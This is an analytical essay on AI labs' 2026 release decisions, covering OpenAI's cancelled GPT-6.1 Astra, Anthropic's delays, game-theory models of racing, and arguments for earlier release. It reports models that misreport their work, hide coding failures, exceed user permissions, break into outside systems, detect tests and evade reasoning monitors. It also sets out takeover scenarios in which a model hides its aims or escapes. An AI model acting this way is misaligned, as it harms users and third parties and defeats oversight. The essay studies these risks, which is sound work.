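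The invented release decision shows why OpenAI could be strict without losing much. In that example, the gain was 10 and the loss was 100, so release was worthwhile if the chance of a hazard was below about 9 per cent. OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so they would have gained only GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement over it. If that improvement was worth 2 instead of 10, release would be worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard was below about 2 per cent.

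The harm also counts only if it goes beyond what GPT-6 Astra could already do, and British testers had found that GPT-6 Astra itself attacked outsiders in simulations. If half the harm would have happened anyway, the limit would rise only to about 4 per cent. A lab with a good model already on sale can reject its successor on weaker evidence than it would need to withhold a first product.

### What OpenAI could have done instead

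OpenAI has not explained publicly why it rejected the alternatives, though the faults themselves suggest some reasons.

OpenAI could have released the model with restrictions. The filters on GPT-6 Astra look for dangerous requests, so they would be little help when the model oversteps on a harmless one. OpenAI could have required the user's approval each time the model used an outside service, or released a writing-only version with no tools. Either restriction would have contained much of the problem with permissions, but customers would have lost some or all of the main improvement, the model's ability to work unattended. The restrictions also would not have made the model's reports more honest.

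A limited release to chosen partners would have shown how often the faults appeared in real work. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview this way because the model was useful to defenders and dangerous mainly in the hands of attackers. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous whoever uses it, and it may misuse a service whose owner never agreed to take part in a trial. A small trial could also miss some of the danger. Baronchelli's research suggests that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they will behave together, and that group size can change the outcome.

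OpenAI could have measured the faults more precisely by holding the model for more of the same tests. The delay would have been worthwhile only if a better estimate might have persuaded the company to launch after all.

The remaining choice was to retrain, and OpenAI in effect did this by keeping the base model for later versions. Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This persistence probably comes from the later stages of training, when developers reward a model for completing tasks. If so, the base model was worth keeping, because building a new one would have taken much time and computing without removing the cause.

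Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that retraining a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. A lab also needs evidence that the improvement holds in situations the tests did not cover.

Cancelling the release did not remove the danger inside OpenAI, which, Jackson points out, had repeatedly failed to contain its models during internal work. The week before the cancellation, the company had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. That pause may have mattered more than the cancellation for preventing this kind of accident.

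### What GPT-6.2 Astra was like

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. It had planned an October launch, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new model's basic prices were 20 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's. On a test of multi-step professional work, it scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost.

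OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is less encouraging about the faults that led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The table compares both later models with GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting of its work | Worse | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
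| Staying within what users authorised | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests, especially those of work done as an agent |

Seven weeks after cancelling one model partly for dishonesty, OpenAI therefore released another that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at one form of honest reporting. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found the new model twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not establish which model it was compared with. The doubling would be serious if the original rate was high, but might matter little if it was very low.

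One possible explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was much more dishonest than GPT-6.2 Astra. Another is that OpenAI objected mainly to the combination of dishonesty and unauthorised action. It may also have lowered its standard after missing one launch. If OpenAI had published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders could check whether the November model would have passed in September.

Matching GPT-6 Astra was also a modest standard, given what the British tests had found. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models face harder situations and the tests become more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

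Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative user feedback and says the model often shows "mission creep", going beyond what the user wanted. This evidence is anecdotal, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. But the mission creep resembles the problem with permissions that Jain described in September.

None of this shows whether the cancellation led to a better model. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders have no baseline, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use.

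Even if GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better than the cancelled model, other changes could explain it. OpenAI had already strengthened its alignment training and the standards models had to meet after the Hugging Face incident in July. It had also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter safety and security requirements, and had restarted one on 28 August, a month before the cancellation. OpenAI could have made the same improvements to GPT-6.2 Astra even if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It might also have learned more about the faults from customers' complaints.

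Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra kept its faults away from customers and the people whose systems the model might have reached, and this benefit doesn't depend on how good the next model was.

### Who could have stopped the launch

Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the decision to the press. The reports do not identify who made the decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate normally makes such decisions, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can review them, and the board can reverse them.

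The framework did not obviously require this cancellation. It tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not lying to users or exceeding permission. It may still have applied indirectly, because GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. If its more capable successor had too, OpenAI would have needed to show that the risk was sufficiently low, which is harder for a model that is skilled at hacking and does not reliably stay within its instructions. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", without saying who had set the bar or whether it was written down.

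The committee gained a firmer position in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Delaware attorney general agreed not to oppose the change on conditions that included a strong role for the committee. The committee, which is part of the nonprofit, can order the company to halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This power matters because the thresholds may not cover faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's. There is no public sign that the committee had to use it in September. The committee also depends on staff and managers to report bad results.

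A public benefit corporation pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. They can therefore refuse a profitable launch because it would endanger people who are neither customers nor shareholders. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security. Under the terms agreed with the attorney general, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

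An ordinary company's directors could probably have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra too. They have wide discretion and could easily argue that selling an agent that deceives its users would damage the company in the long run. The special duties matter more when most of the harm from a launch would fall on outsiders, so that the launch would be profitable even after lawsuits and lost trust. The September decision doesn't show what OpenAI's directors would do in that case.

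Members of the public who might be harmed also have little power to enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty under the balancing rule to people who merely have an interest in the public purpose, and Delaware law lets shareholders sue over the balance only if they hold a large enough stake, usually 2 per cent. The attorney general can act on the agreed terms, but would first need to know that something had gone wrong.

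### Customers and investors

OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual conference for developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Jackson reports that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, but these promises do not show how many people left. OpenAI still had recent models to sell. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the previous week.

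Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and thought OpenAI must have known this before it made the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to all of that month's incidents and paused training, so their reaction doesn't measure the effect of this cancellation alone. An investor could also reasonably prefer a missed launch to an agent that breaks into a customer's systems and hides it. But if investors punish a lab more for disclosing a fault than for having one, managers have a reason to fix problems quietly, or to release the model and say less.

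### Whether a company should make this decision

Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Labs gain financially from having the best model, and a rival may get ahead if one lab delays. Another company, or OpenAI under more pressure, might release a model with the same faults. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Barez also called for independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for governments, rather than AI companies, to set enforceable limits.

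A reader replied under Jackson's article that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI created it. That is a fair defence of a company's right to withhold a product, which few people dispute. Jackson's objection matters when a company wants to release a model that it should withhold. Baronchelli compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. Carmakers also do much of their own testing, but they must meet public safety standards, and in many countries a regulator can order a recall.

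A better reply is that OpenAI had the evidence first, because its researchers had the model and the results of earlier ones. They could also stop the launch without convincing an outside agency. A government reviewer might have taken longer or looked only for hacking ability, and the hold on GPT-5.6 gives little reason to think officials would have explained themselves better. But a regulator could be given the power to block a release without taking that power away from the lab. OpenAI could then still have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and the regulator could have stopped it if OpenAI had not.

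The other suspicion is that OpenAI cancelled the model for publicity. Warnings about dangerous models can make a lab's technology sound impressive, and this one came the day before both the developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives. OpenAI also told the Journal that its future models would be even more capable.

Jackson expected this charge and replied that many people working on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors were not rewarding such warnings. The faults are also poor advertising. Withholding a model because it hacks too well at least advertises a skill, but few businesses want to buy an agent that acts without permission and misreports its work. OpenAI may still have chosen the timing for political or commercial reasons, even if the safety problem was real. The company could answer much of the suspicion by giving an independent evaluator the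 cancelled model's scores and the standard it failed to meet.

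## Anthropic's November 2026 delays and the problem of rivals

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed some of its work, although its chief executive thought the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that waits with its rivals so close behind has to consider what they will do in the meantime.

### What Anthropic delayed

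Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the delays on 30 November, and reporters disagreed about what they covered. The six-week delay applied only to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, according to the paragraph quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. For the Associated Press, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, correctly reported that the delay was to training, and gave its length as at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's release, merging the pretraining delay with Anthropic's separate decision to pause some releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,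 reports one further delay, to using new models for research.

| What Anthropic postponed | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the model's weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were below the standard that more capable models need |
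| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | To take a first step towards a limit on how fast AI can improve AI |

Only the pause in general release kept models from customers. Anthropic already had a bad result for its filters, so ending the hold depends on improving them rather than on more tests of the models' abilities. The hold therefore has a clearer purpose than the two weeks OpenAI spent on GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Anthropic has not published the standard its filters must meet, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company later lowers it.

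The pretraining delay was a different kind of decision because there was no finished model to test. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

It is unclear how far the six-week delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the race was so close. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Data that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives this some support. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the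 November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the best that Anthropic sells. Anthropic had therefore completed a major pretraining run at about the time the delay began, though it may still have wanted to start another immediately. A second reader thought that a fake pause announced so publicly would bring out a whistleblower.

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods. The delay can still serve Anthropic's stated aim of better security and alignment when training resumes. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares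 rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

### When a rival may do the harm anyway

A rival changes the value of a hold even if it never learns about it. If another lab releases a similar model and causes the same harm anyway, the hold prevents nothing, just as when equally dangerous open weights are already public. If q is the chance of this in the invented release decision, then

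value of the test = ps(1 − q)L − (1 − p)fB = 4(1 − q) − 0.95

| Chance that a rival does the same harm anyway | Value of the test | Longest worthwhile hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.05 | 12.2 weeks |
| 25% | 2.05 | 8.2 weeks |
| 50% | 1.05 | 4.2 weeks |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.2 weeks |

The eight-week test is barely worth running at 25 per cent. A lab can therefore convince itself that most delays aren't worthwhile by being moderately pessimistic about its competitors, and it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic.

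The calculation also depends on the type of harm. A criminal who needs only one capable model to design a pathogen may gain little from a second. But if the danger is an agent that breaks into other people's systems while doing ordinary work, two careless labs will cause roughly twice as many break-ins as one. In that case, the rival's release doesn't justify lowering L from 100.

Labs can also easily misjudge the losses from a delay. If a customer buys from a rival during the hold, the lab loses the sale but the customer still has a model. The public loses only the difference in value between the two products, plus whatever extra harm the rival's model does. A close rival therefore increases the sales a lab loses by waiting but, if the rival is reasonably careful, reduces the loss to the public.

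The larger difficulty is that q depends on the other lab's decision, and that lab is doing the same calculation, so each may release because it expects the other to.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs have finished similar models. Each can hold its model for testing or release it now. The payoffs below are invented and include only each lab's own gains, with Lab A's listed first.

| | Lab B holds | Lab B releases |
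|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Lab A releases | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B holds, A gets 7 by releasing and 5 by holding. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 2 by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 3 each, though both would have preferred to hold and get 5 each. Better information about the models would not help, since neither lab is uncertain about anything.

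A penalty of 3 for releasing an untested model reverses this. A lab that released alone would get 4, less than the 5 it would get by holding, and if both released they would get nothing. Any penalty above 2 is enough. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each lab wants to do the opposite of the other, so one releases and the other holds. Someone also has to decide what counts as tested, because labs will run weak tests if a week of weak testing is enough to avoid the penalty.

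Labs also face this choice repeatedly, because each releases several models a year. If each lab would respond to the other's early release by never holding again, a lab that releases early gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Holding is then worthwhile for any lab that values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if each lab can see whether the other is holding and expects more rounds. The prospect of later losses won't deter a lab that believes its current model will decide the race.

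### Models of races

Real labs choose when to release, and economists call a contest over who moves first a preemption game. If both labs would do best to test for eight weeks, lab B can gain by releasing after seven, which gives lab A a reason to release after six. The dates keep getting earlier until releasing first is so premature that it is worth no more than releasing second.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes their profits equal, because the race to be first uses up the advantage of being first. This result does not always hold with more than two firms. The paper also shows that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can adopt late, which is the best outcome they can share. Much therefore depends on how far a lab falls behind by coming second. Anthropic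 let OpenAI go first with ChatGPT in 2022 and evidently survived coming second, at least that time, since it raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which the winner builds the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the level of safety it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster among n teams is

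1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas produce these chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
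| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in most cases so does adding competitors. Surprisingly, so does knowing where the teams stand. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more to gain from cutting its precautions than a team that doesn't know its position. The model leaves out other uses of this knowledge, such as checking that a rival is keeping an agreement.

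Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds real-options theory and a catastrophe that hits everyone. The paper, which first circulated in 2025, has two players, with the United States and China in mind, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, has a safe system worth V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

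leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player will want to lead once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

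With π = 0.9, I = 1 and D = 100, for example, the region runs from about V = 1.1 to V = 12.2. If V is 5, the leader expects −6.5 and the follower −10, so each player would rather lead. But this comparison assumes that somebody deploys now. If neither did, both would get 0, which is better than leading or following. Tan leaves calculating the value of waiting to later research. The result explains why fear of a catastrophe may not stop a race when each side is sure the other is about to deploy, but it does not show that two labs must race if they can see each other waiting.

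In the paper, a player that thinks itself safer than its rival also has an extra reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. If it rates itself at 0.9 and its rival at 0.8, the extra reason is worth 10 in the example. A player that takes catastrophe more seriously will therefore race harder, and two players can each believe that they are the careful one. Tan gives Amodei as an example.

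Tan's main remedies are liability and sharing the prize. The player would post collateral before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the collateral must be at least 2D, or 200 here, and admits that nobody could post that much against global ruin. But in the equation the player loses the collateral only if a catastrophe happens, while in the text the player loses it for any uncertified deployment. If the loss is certain, collateral of 2(1 − π)D, or only 20, is enough. Sharing the prize would be a more drastic change, since the loser would need about 48 per cent of it. A follow-up paper, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the gains of the race, to pay for faster safety research.

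Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. Events in the autumn of 2026 are some evidence against this, at least for companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and AI had begun to speed up its own development.

### Safety frameworks and careless rivals

Labs have addressed the problem of rivals in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

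Google's framework has no such list of conditions, but it takes rival models into account, so a careless release by another company can make Google's model easier to approve. Anthropic no longer needs an exception, because it has dropped its general promise to pause. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, but Amodei says American labs are seldom far apart, so that promise may rarely apply.

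The case for such clauses uses the same arithmetic as the table of rivals above. A lab that expects to make an exception should also say so beforehand, because it might otherwise ignore its rules under pressure. A clause can also deter a rival from releasing early. In the two-lab game, if B knows that A will respond at once to an early release, B can no longer get 7. It gets 5 if it holds and 3 if it releases early, so it will hold.

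But a clause deters a rival only if the rival cares about the response. A lab that releases because it is short of money, or that publishes open weights to weaken its competitors, may not care. Its release lowers the standard for everyone else. Three labs could each promise to stay slightly safer than the least careful developer and all end up close to that developer's level. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether the condition is met while it is losing sales. No exception is justified for harms that add up, such as break-ins by badly behaved agents.

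A clause would be easier to defend if an outside evaluator had to confirm that the rival's model was as dangerous as the lab claimed.

### Proposals for waiting together

In September Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between labs would be legally difficult and need government support. Competitors that agree on when to sell their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. In his November essay, Amodei therefore proposed legislation that would require labs to assess the risks each time they began to train or internally deploy a frontier model. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure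 meant to prevent secret and arbitrary decisions.

A power to block releases serves the same purpose as the penalty in the two-lab game, and it would cover all American labs at once. It would also address some of the complaints about the June holds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the new law. Without that liability, a lab could treat a passed test as permission to stop looking for faults.

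Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. To slow AI more generally, he considered limiting the computing power that labs spend on research, but preferred to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety has improved enough. A lab would then benefit from solving the safety problem sooner. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power. Thresholds work only if someone correctly judges whether the safety work is good enough, and the methods for judging this are weak.

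OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

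Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. This loss is often expressed as perplexity, and a lower figure generally means a stronger model. Each lab would commit not to go below a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would apply before a lab had a finished product to sell, when it would be less tempted to release.

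Models would also reach the limits quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied OpenAI's figures for METR and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, models would move from one limit to the next in about one year if the same step would previously have taken seven.

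Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return, but had three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game. Finally, a limit on loss would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which could make a model within the limit as dangerous as one beyond it. Comparing results between labs would also be difficult, because OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code. Labs would first need a shared test that none of them could train on.

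Publishing the figures carries the risk that Armstrong and colleagues identified, since each lab now knows more precisely how close the other is. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Publishing is a reasonable risk if the labs go on to agree on limits, because they need measurements to enforce them. If no agreement follows, the labs will have taken on the risk without gaining the limits.

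None of this binds labs in China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough for researchers to study what goes wrong. He thought researchers would have learned little from slowing down in 2023.

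Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60 to 90 day waiting period from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed, it would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

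These forecasts are very uncertain, as the group says, and a pause that China did not join would use up some of the lead. But the disagreement affects what a national law can achieve. American labs might be able to give safety researchers most of an extra year by waiting together, but rules that bind only those labs cannot give researchers ten years if they need that long.

### Whether restraint spreads

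Amodei argues that a leading lab can change its rivals' behaviour by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. In the two-lab game, a lab would hold without any law if holding gained it more than 2 in recruits, customers and reputation.

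Some safety practices have spread among AI companies. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, though governments were also asking for them. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A lab can follow these practices and still sell its model to most customers.

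Delays have a poorer record. OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back the first Claude, and it released Astra to the public less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, which suggests it did not expect others to follow.

The events of autumn 2026 do not clearly show that one lab's caution led another to delay. Amodei called for slower development in September, and later that month OpenAI paused some training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI attributed those decisions to incidents involving its own agents and faults it had found in the model. Anthropic's delays came about two months after OpenAI's, so OpenAI could as easily have influenced Anthropic, or both labs could have been reacting to the same alarming events that summer. OpenAI's decision to publish its loss figures is better evidence of influence,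 because Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when explaining it, and Anthropic then published its own figures. However, a lab gives up much less by publishing a chart than by postponing a product.

Mowshowitz objects that a lab that stays ahead to set an example also speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully. If the example works almost as well from second place, a lab could hold back a finished model for longer and lose little influence. Anthropic has not said how much influence it thinks it would lose.

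## The argument for releasing sooner

Even if every rival agreed to wait, a lab's staff would usually keep using a model while its release was delayed, including to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that long delays may therefore do more harm than good. The author mainly worries that a misaligned AI, with goals no human chose, could take control of the world, or that an AI could do so on behalf of one person or a small group.

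### From a held model to its successors

The argument concerns a model that can carry out AI research and that a lab gives to its staff but not to the public. The model helps to build a more capable successor, which then helps to build the next. A model that does most of this work can influence the goals of the models that follow. If it is misaligned or serves only a few people, its successors may also be misaligned or serve only those people.

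The author thinks that once a lab has a model capable of taking over, a safety check before general release is unlikely to stop it. The model might hide its aims during tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, escape, or be stolen. Competition would also push the lab to launch something so useful. A better time to intervene is several models earlier, when the lab first hands its research over to an AI.

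A long delay before release widens the gap between the models inside the lab and those the public can use. Society then has less time to understand the technology and react to it, only a few people can use the strongest systems, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker ones. The essay therefore advises against delaying general release unless the lab also slows development and internal deployment. It recommends that labs publicly release each model that is close to automating AI research before using it in their own research.

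The author illustrates this with AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which only one company and a few officials see the decisive advances. The scenario shows that the steps are consistent with one another, but not that they are likely, and the essay gives no real case in which a wider gap caused harm. The author also suspects that making labs liable for serious harm would delay releases without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. This reasoning looked weaker by the end of July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests.

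### How wide the gap is

*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) estimates the capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models using a METR chart that dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models led the public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable 5 was offline. These points do not measure how much more dangerous the internal models were. The unreleased November model in Kaplan's charts suggests that a gap remains.

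Delaying a release by the same amount of time also leaves a wider gap when progress is faster. At the rate OpenAI's pretraining loss has improved since early 2026, the company makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in nearly ten months.

Companies may hold back models for competitive reasons as well as for safety. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that they may keep models that speed up AI research to themselves so as not to help their competitors. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what labs would do with such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep them internal and four expected a public release. Others pointed to the commercial pressure to sell them.

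The worked example did not count the gap as part of the harm from delay. If the gap added an expected harm of 0.1 a week to the existing 0.25, the longest worthwhile hold for the good test would fall from about 12 weeks to just under nine. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating the harm from the gap, but anyone who thinks it is large should want shorter holds or tighter limits on internal use.

### Where the author has doubts

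The essay accepts that delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces risk in the short term. It finds the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because general release also shows people what to prepare for and gives more defenders access. Permanently keeping public models well behind the strongest ones might be the best protection against misuse, as long as defenders had the stronger models. But this would be expensive, and if a lab ever stopped holding its models back, the public would face a sudden jump in capability.

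The author thinks the largest drawback of early release may be that it speeds up rivals, who can use the new model in their own research or train on its answers. That would bring dangerous AI sooner and reduce the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this drawback, and notes that a lab could try to block the use of its models for frontier research.

The author tentatively concludes that it would have been best to release Claude Mythos Preview soon after training. Anthropic had by then kept it from general release for four months. The main reason given is that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for justifying a delay, because hacking attacks that closed dozens of hospitals would also be a good reason to wait, even though they would not threaten the world.

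### Facts that appear only after release

OpenAI has long made a simpler case for early release. Under what it calls iterative deployment, a lab releases a series of gradually better models, learns from how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI says this has taught it things about misuse that it could not have learned from research alone. Sam Altman told an interviewer in 2025 that the only way to address AI's risks properly was to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

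The policy assumes that progress is gradual enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next. OpenAI also allows for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit it to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

Hanemann pointed out that the value of waiting depends on how the missing information arrives. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* draws a similar distinction for construction projects. The price of materials may change whether or not a firm builds, so uncertainty about prices is a reason to wait. But the firm learns how much work a project needs only by doing the work, so uncertainty about the amount of work is a reason to start. An AI lab faces both kinds of uncertainty. Its testers can find a dangerous skill before release, but they can observe how millions of people come to rely on the model only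 after release.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, and concludes that people should adopt it gradually. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that this conclusion changes if people learn about the harms only by using the technology.

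In a hypothetical example with two periods, a model has a 10 per cent chance of being hazardous. In each period it is released, it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is hazardous, so releasing it for a single period has an expected value of 9 − 10 = −1. By the end of the first period, the lab will know for certain whether the model is hazardous, either whether or not it has released the model or only if it has.

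| | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Lab can withdraw the model; time reveals a hazard | 8 | 9 |
| Lab can withdraw the model; only release reveals it | 8 | 0 |
| Lab cannot withdraw the model; time reveals a hazard | −2 | 9 |
| Lab cannot withdraw the model; only release reveals it | −2 | 0 |

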